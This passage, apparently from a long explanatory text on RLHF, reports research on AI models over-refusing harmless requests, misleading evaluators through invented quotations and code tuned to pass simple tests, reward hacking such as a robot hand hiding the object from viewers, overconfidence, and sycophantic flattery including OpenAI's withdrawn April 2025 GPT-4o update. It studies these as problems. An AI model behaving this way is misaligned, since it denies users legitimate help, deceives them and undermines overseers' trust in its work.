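When the Llama model was trained on refusals that opened with a stock apology, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the apology was removed, it explained how to blow up a balloon but still refused to explain how to blow up a house. Kim and Kim argue that repeating a stock phrase after every alarming request teaches the model to react to alarming words instead of what the request means. Moving the apology to the end of the reply also helped. An explanation specific to the request, such as why counterfeiting money is illegal, teaches the model something about counterfeiting.

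Mistral's false refusals fell by about two thirds between its first and last rows, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from at most 1% to between 6% and 8%. The percentages are far higher than a user of a commercial chatbot would see, because the models were small, had very little safety training, and were tested on prompts chosen to confuse them. The experiment used only SFT, but preference training could teach the same shortcut if raters' risky prompts nearly all contain alarming words and the replies they prefer nearly all contain an apology.

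### From refusing to answering safely

Another weakness of flat refusals is that they depend on guessing what the user intends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's o3 model in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The model supplied the current, wire length and resistance needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away when the request was in dry technical language, but refused when a request for much the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Someone with bad intentions could therefore get the answer by wording the request technically.

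In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI judged the model's replies instead of users' requests. The model learned to answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one score from 0 to 1 measured how well the reply followed OpenAI's written policy, and another measured how helpful it was. The reward was the product of the two.

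Suppose a user asks how thieves break into cars, which OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer in general terms. With invented scores, Llama 2's rule for risky prompts and OpenAI's product would reward three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2's rule | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
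| Overview of common methods | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Neither rule gives any credit to a reply containing the instructions. Llama 2's rule scores the flat refusal slightly higher than the overview, because helpfulness does not count on a risky prompt, while OpenAI's rule scores the overview much higher. But Meta asked for explanations and further information in safe replies, so in practice its safety model may have scored a flat refusal somewhat lower.

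OpenAI tested the change by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' replies to real ChatGPT prompts about illegal or dangerous activities. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, with 90% of its replies rated safe compared with 85%, but the two models differ in many other ways.

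Yuan and colleagues also found that the new version's mistakes were less serious. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its replies. But in automatic grading, it broke the policy slightly more often on openly malicious requests.

On OpenAI's four-point scale for automatically grading helpfulness, a flat refusal earns 1, general safety advice earns 2 and a useful alternative earns 3. The new version gained more than a full point on malicious requests, but it could do so without giving any of the help the user wanted. Some legitimate users also get less help. GPT-5 declined to give the firework figures and suggested the manufacturer's data sheet, so a licensed technician would have got more from o3.

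*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

This shift makes older measurements harder to interpret, because many tests count only refusals as safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied two automatic judges to the same replies. One checked whether the model had complied and the other whether the reply was harmful, and their results did not match. After further training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered dangerous questions with a single letter, which the second judge often mislabelled as unsafe. Such training can also make a chatbot less safe in reality. A violation rate therefore means little unless the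 reader knows which prompts and judge produced it.

### How often ordinary users meet either problem

All these tests use prompts that invite harmful replies, but everyday safety depends more on how models reply when nobody is trying to provoke them. Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence on this, because their raters labelled replies to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, insults to protected groups and harmful advice all appeared too rarely to show a significant difference between the models.

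Those models included GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. Even a base model seldom writes anything abusive when someone asks it for a product description, and most of the text it learned from is harmless. An automatic classifier rated only about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's original training data as probably toxic. The base model's 24.6% on ToxiGen came from prompts about groups that are common targets of hatred. RLHF can greatly reduce bad replies to provocative prompts but make little difference to a typical conversation, where bad replies were already rare.

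But OpenAI's customers in 2021 and early 2022 were mostly developers and businesses trying out a product, while the public asks chatbots about sex, drugs, crime and illness. If one request in 100 concerns something illegal or dangerous, and a chatbot handles 10% of those unsafely, as reviewers judged GPT-5 to do in 2025, then roughly one reply in 1,000 would be unsafe. Llama 2 wrongly refused one in 2,000 ordinary prompts. At these rates, a person who sends ten requests a day would get three or four unsafe replies and about two needless refusals a year.

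The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and the two rates come from different models, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also an average, and people's experiences differ widely. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist researching a murder will run into unsafe replies and needless refusals far more often than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets, who may never see an unsafe reply.

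## False and overconfident answers

False answers are harder for raters to catch than insults. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish three-year-old, and two well-written replies recommend different doses. A rater can see at once which reply is warmer or better organised, but has to look up which dose is right. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per comparison have an incentive to skip this.

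### What raters miss

Suppose also that the reply with the wrong dose sounds more confident. Every rater who notices the error prefers the correct reply, but 60% of those who miss it prefer the wrong one. If one rater in five notices the error, the correct reply wins 52% of comparisons. If only one in ten notices, it wins 46%, and training makes the wrong dose more likely. With these invented numbers, the correct reply wins most comparisons only if more than one rater in six notices the error.

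Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people judged flat images of a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce simple carelessness, but they regard people's readiness to approve convincing falsehoods as a fundamental limit, because RLHF rewards approval rather than truth.

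### Where the training reduces false answers

Raters can judge a reply's accuracy more easily when they can compare it with a source text. On tasks where the reply should use only information from that text, such as summarizing, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's replies and 41% of GPT-3's.

They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but call the improvement "small but significant". Both can be true if GPT-3 rarely gave such answers. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give uninformative answers rather than false ones, and did so more reliably than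 GPT-3.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a larger gain. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, but much better after RLHF. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it chose "yes" instead of the proverb's "no". OpenAI had not checked the RLHF data for the test's questions, whose presence could have inflated the score.

RLHF is well suited to correcting popular myths because many raters already know the right answer or can find it in seconds, and the base model has probably learned from pages that correct the myth as well as pages that repeat it. It is less suited to correcting the child's dose of an uncommon medicine, since few raters know the dose or can find it quickly, and the base model has probably seen few pages that correct mistakes about it.

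### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when people cannot check everything. They compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes, far too little to read the whole passage, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The table shows how often people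 accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot leaderboard | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first reading experiment, the share of people's judgements that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People were not trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer checking the programs and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before.

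Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards its arguments were coherent, but sometimes relied on invented evidence. Made-up quotations and statistics in an argument about the economics of open-access journals convinced one evaluator, who mentioned the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests people tend to write. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test.

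The experiments used small models, hard tasks and tight time limits, and the programming reward only imitated the way people check code, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a commercial chatbot. But the parent asking about paracetamol, unlike the participants, has no passage to consult and no bonus for catching a mistake. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models got more answers right and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

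### Confidence that stops matching accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a suitable warning. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE):

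$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here *n_m* is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Imagine a model that answers 200 health questions before and after post-training:

| Stage | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |
| Before | 80% | 100 | 80 | 0 points |
| After | 70% | 40 | 26 | 5 points |
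| After | 95% | 160 | 124 | 17.5 points |

The number of correct answers increases from 140 to 150, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.15. Someone who trusts the 95% figure expects 8 wrong answers among those 160 and gets 36.

Real models change in much the same way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, the finished chatbots were about 5 percentage points more accurate than their base models, but their calibration error was 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the base models.

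Those figures come from probabilities inside the model, which users never see. The models were also overconfident when they had to state, as a percentage, how likely an answer was to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error of these stated percentages was already 0.35 in the base model and rose to 0.51 in the chatbot. On average, the chatbots' stated percentages were about 18 points higher when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor check. Users can get a somewhat better one by presenting the chatbot's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right.

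Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models start out well calibrated. If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, so training to predict text tends to close the gap. Training for reward doesn't correct confidence in this way. Suppose a model gives one dose in 70% of its answers and another in 30%, matching each dose's chance of being right. If the reward model scores the likelier dose one point higher and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.5, the ideal solution raises that dose's share to 95%. The chatbot is then right 68% of the time instead of 58%, but it gives the likelier dose 95% of the time even though that dose has only a 70% chance of being right.

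Unlike the reward model in that example, real ones are often biased towards confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to favour replies that express high confidence, whether or not the replies are correct.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a single model on the same data in three ways, and SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO did not. But *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every stage of Olmo 2's post-training made calibration worse. Some of the disagreement may come from how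 the studies measured confidence. *BaseCal* used the average probability of an answer's tokens, which depends partly on wording, while Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers and counted how many agreed in meaning.

The base model's better-calibrated confidence estimates can still be used after post-training. Tan and colleagues fed a Llama chatbot's answers to trivia questions back into its base model and used the base model's probabilities to measure confidence. This reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03.

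### Why chatbots guess

Some false answers are not caused by human feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

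Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those nine, if a model has a 60% chance of getting the paracetamol dose right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who choose the version with the best scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

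Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to deduct points for mistakes accordingly. With a threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*) points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero only when *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses one point, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right still earns 0.2 points on average. At 90%, a mistake loses nine points and the same guess loses 3 on average, so the model does better to decline.

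Little of this argument is specific to RLHF. A developer who used only SFT would face the same tests, and Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The argument also shows only that guessing raises test scores, not how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from optimizing for those scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration gets worse because developers generally don't measure it.

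Human feedback can make a chatbot's answers more hedged or more confident. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, and the model ended up hedging too much. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters who follow their own taste often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model inherits that preference. They may also prefer replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. RLHF contributes to false and overconfident answers to the extent that developers let these preferences determine the reward, but better raters would not fix the flaws in the tests used to evaluate chatbots.

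### Search, automatic checks and recent error rates

Without search, chatbots still seldom admit ignorance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, an October 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 44% correctly and 52% wrongly, leaving about 4% unanswered. *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of another knowledge test correctly, a record at the time. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, meaning that it answered 86% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, that makes 57 right, about 37 wrong and about 6 declined.

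Chatbots make far fewer factual errors when they can search the web. Two charts that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, include results on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in short biographies. With web access, the error rate of the reasoning model o3 fell from 24.2% to 5.7%, and that of GPT-5's reasoning version fell from 3.7% to 1.0%. Search lets the model consult a text instead of relying on memory, and InstructGPT already invented less on tasks of that kind. It also gives the user a source to open.

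Automatic checks have a more mixed effect. They reward correctness instead of approval, which helped in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. But if training gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, it uses the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise in tests. *CALIBER* (2026) tries to address this by having a model state its confidence before and after working through a problem, and rewarding it for realistic confidence as well as for the right answer.

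A model that is good at problems with checkable answers is not necessarily accurate in conversation. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of replies from o3, a reasoning model, contained at least one major false claim, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-5's reasoning version had a much lower rate, 4.8%. Even at that rate, a user in 2025 was far more likely to encounter a serious factual error than an insult.

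### Health answers

Newer models make fewer of these errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts, one of which consisted of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to produce errors, so the results do not show how likely a parent is to get a wrong dose. If the older model made an error in 10% of replies to such parents, a 60% reduction would lower that to 4%.

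OpenAI also scores health replies against lists of criteria. On HealthBench, its general health test, the score rose from 51.4 to 55.0 out of 100 between the same two models. On the hardest questions it rose from 22.9 to 31.4, and on a version for clinicians from 38.4 to 54.0. These scores include a deduction for length, because longer replies can meet more criteria without being more useful. The scores are not percentages of correct answers, and OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from human feedback.

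In at least one comparison, a newer model's confidence in its medical answers was also a better guide to whether they were right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When the models gave their chosen answers a probability of about 96%, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. A parent asking about a dose of paracetamol may leave out the child's weight, or a cold remedy the child has already had that also contains paracetamol. If the chatbot doesn't ask, it can give a dose that is correct in general but wrong for that child.

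## Flattery and agreement with the user

Many users reveal the answer they hope to hear. One thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and another thinks a friend's failing restaurant is a good place for the family's savings. A chatbot that agrees with either of them is being sycophantic. Raters may like such replies slightly more than they should, and RLHF can exaggerate that preference.

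### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the ideal solution used in the earlier example of rude, evasive and helpful replies. That solution multiplies each reply's starting share by exp(reward/β). The paper's formulas look different because it uses β for the reciprocal of the KL penalty's weight.

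Let *g* be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other reply. The average of *g* is then the share of replies that agree, and training changes it by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The right-hand side involves only the replies the model gave before reinforcement learning. The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance, which is positive if agreeing replies tend to have a larger exp(r/β) than the others. Training therefore makes a chatbot more sycophantic if agreement is over-represented among high-reward replies, and less sycophantic if it is under-represented.

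With a large β, training changes the model only a little, and the direction depends on a simpler comparison. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[r\mid\text{agrees}]>\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[r\mid\text{corrects}]$$

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model agrees with users that muscle turns into fat 40% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. The odds of agreement start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the agreement rate rises to 52%. At β = 0.25, training multiplies them by exp(2), or 7.39, and the rate rises to 83%.

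A model that is already sure of the answer changes much less. For small changes, the increase is roughly *p*(1−*p*) times the reward gap divided by β, where *p* is the starting rate of agreement. The factor *p*(1−*p*) is 0.24 when *p* is 40%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. If the model almost never endorses the belief, training has few agreeing replies to reward. With the same gap of 0.5, the exact results are:

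| Agreement before | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A model's confidence only partly protects it from learning to agree with the user. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula predicts that even the model in the last row would agree almost always, though real training stops far short of that.

The average gap can also be misleading when training is strong. For example, nine in ten agreeing replies might be smooth and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction because the crude replies have very low rewards. Very gentle training would make agreement slightly less common. At β = 1, training almost eliminates the crude replies but makes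 the smooth ones more common, and the overall agreement rate rises from 40% to 47%. Training can therefore remove obvious flattery while increasing subtle flattery. Agreement can also become less common despite having a higher average reward, if a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards.

### Why raters might reward agreement

Raters may find a reply kinder when it agrees with the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception. A rater who thinks muscle turns into fat will see a reply that agrees as the accurate one.

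This second possibility led Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that feedback from users should produce more sycophancy than feedback from independent raters, because a person judging replies to their own prompt always shares the belief behind it. They did not test this. InstructGPT's data came mostly from contractors ranking replies to customers' prompts, which should have reduced the risk of sycophancy. A chatbot's thumbs-up button carries more risk because it collects feedback from users.

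### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by taking questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

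Three reward models of very different sizes gave the agreeing replies a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so training a chatbot with them should make it less sycophantic.

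The researchers checked this prediction with a simple substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot writes several replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased the rate of sycophancy on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. They also compared a Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same model after further reinforcement learning with PPO. Over the full set of prompts, the PPO version was more sycophantic. Both versions had gone through SFT, so SFT cannot explain the difference.

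The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. For the agreeing replies, the researchers instructed the model never to admit that the user might be wrong, so those replies may also have sounded more confident and encouraging. They did not control for tone or length, and reward models tend to score confident wording higher. The reward models tested also had at most 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. A few questions had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

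### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the following penalty stops training from increasing agreement while changing the rest of the chatbot's behaviour as little as possible:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

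In the muscle example, every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction, so λ is 0.5 and the agreement rate stays at 40%. This penalty prevents training from making the model endorse the false belief more often. A developer who wants the model to endorse it less often than before training needs a larger penalty.

Applying the penalty is harder than calculating it, because the developer needs a detector that identifies when the user is wrong and the reply agrees. Agreement is often implicit, as when a reply mentions only the facts that suit the user. If the detector misses some cases, training may push the chatbot towards them. Penalising all agreement would avoid the need to know who is right, but it would teach the chatbot to argue with users who are correct. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar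 deduction reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had given users' approval more influence in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

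OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably made the shift larger.

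A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score flattery two points above correction. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, correction leads by 0.7 points. At 40%, flattery leads by 0.2. Flattery takes the lead once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, so a few small adjustments can together reverse the direction of training even if no single one would.

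Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its changed tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the model.

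The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

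With Meta's failed twelfth version of its AI characters, the reward model's scores rose but people used the characters less, so the user test revealed the fault. OpenAI's user test could not do the same, because people liked the faulty behaviour. An A/B test can show that a reward model has misjudged what users enjoy, but it is a poor way to find out whether what they enjoy is good for them.

OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't prove that users' ratings caused the problem. It also doesn't show that human feedback always leads to flattery. OpenAI says its main reward signal restrained sycophancy, but it doesn't say how much of that signal came from human raters.

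### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A chatbot can flatter a user without saying anything false, for example by siding with someone who asks whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta approved of what users had done or planned to do.

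On general requests for advice, the models approved 49% more often than people did, according to the paper's summary. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because a chart of the results labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%. That would put the models' approval rate at about 88%, compared with about 58% if the increase is relative.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one post about leaving rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home.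 GPT-4o blamed the park and called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The approval rate was 47% among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, but a typical model gave only about 1,400 such replies. Roughly one in ten of all its replies therefore endorsed the act, which is still a lot of approval for forgery and lying.

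### What one flattering conversation did

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that did not.

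| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare the average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one. Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where a 10% reduction was about half a point on the scale. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. But this was the effect of a single conversation, and some people consult a chatbot about every argument they have.

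Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

When the researchers made a reply less warm but kept its content the same, its effect on participants' judgement did not change significantly. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, although they trusted it less. Flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

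According to Stanford University (2026), users could not tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable, partly because its replies rarely stated directly that they were right. One user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model's reply was that this was "unconventional" and seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A rater who skims such a reply may easily mistake it for balanced advice.

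### Objections to the study

In July 2026, *Science* published a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments established cause and effect, but questioned the comparison with people. Meng argued, as quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that Reddit comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, where people flatter one another too. A friend who hears about a quarrel will often take the speaker's side. Meng also warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

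In a reply also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argued that no single group of people is the right standard, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because many people see AI as neutral. Paid online workers gave similar judgements. They conceded that close friends might answer differently.

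Meng's objection matters more for the 49% figure than for the experiments. Even if friends flatter as much as chatbots do, a user who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion and gets the loyal support of a friend has been misled. But the objection makes it harder to say how much approval is too much.

The experiments also compared only an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, and no participants considered the dispute without AI. The results therefore don't show whether the flattering chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot would have. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

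### An experiment with the opposite result

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) raises this objection and includes people who got no AI advice. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in stocks or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

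The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what they were already inclined to do. But it moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

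Flattery still cancelled most of the benefit of the advice. The more sycophantic chatbot raised points supporting the user's leaning 77% of the time, and the gap between people's choices was about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because even one-sided advice mentioned things people had overlooked, and an overlooked point is more likely to go against their leaning.

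These results don't contradict the Science study, because the decisions were different. Few people feel that dividing three dollars with a stranger reflects on their character, while a quarrel with a sister involves pride, and the chatbot gets only one side of it. The restaurant investor's decision falls somewhere in between. A chatbot that praises the plan but mentions that restaurants often fail might help that user more than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may do more harm when people's identity or self-image is at stake.

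### What users like and what serves them

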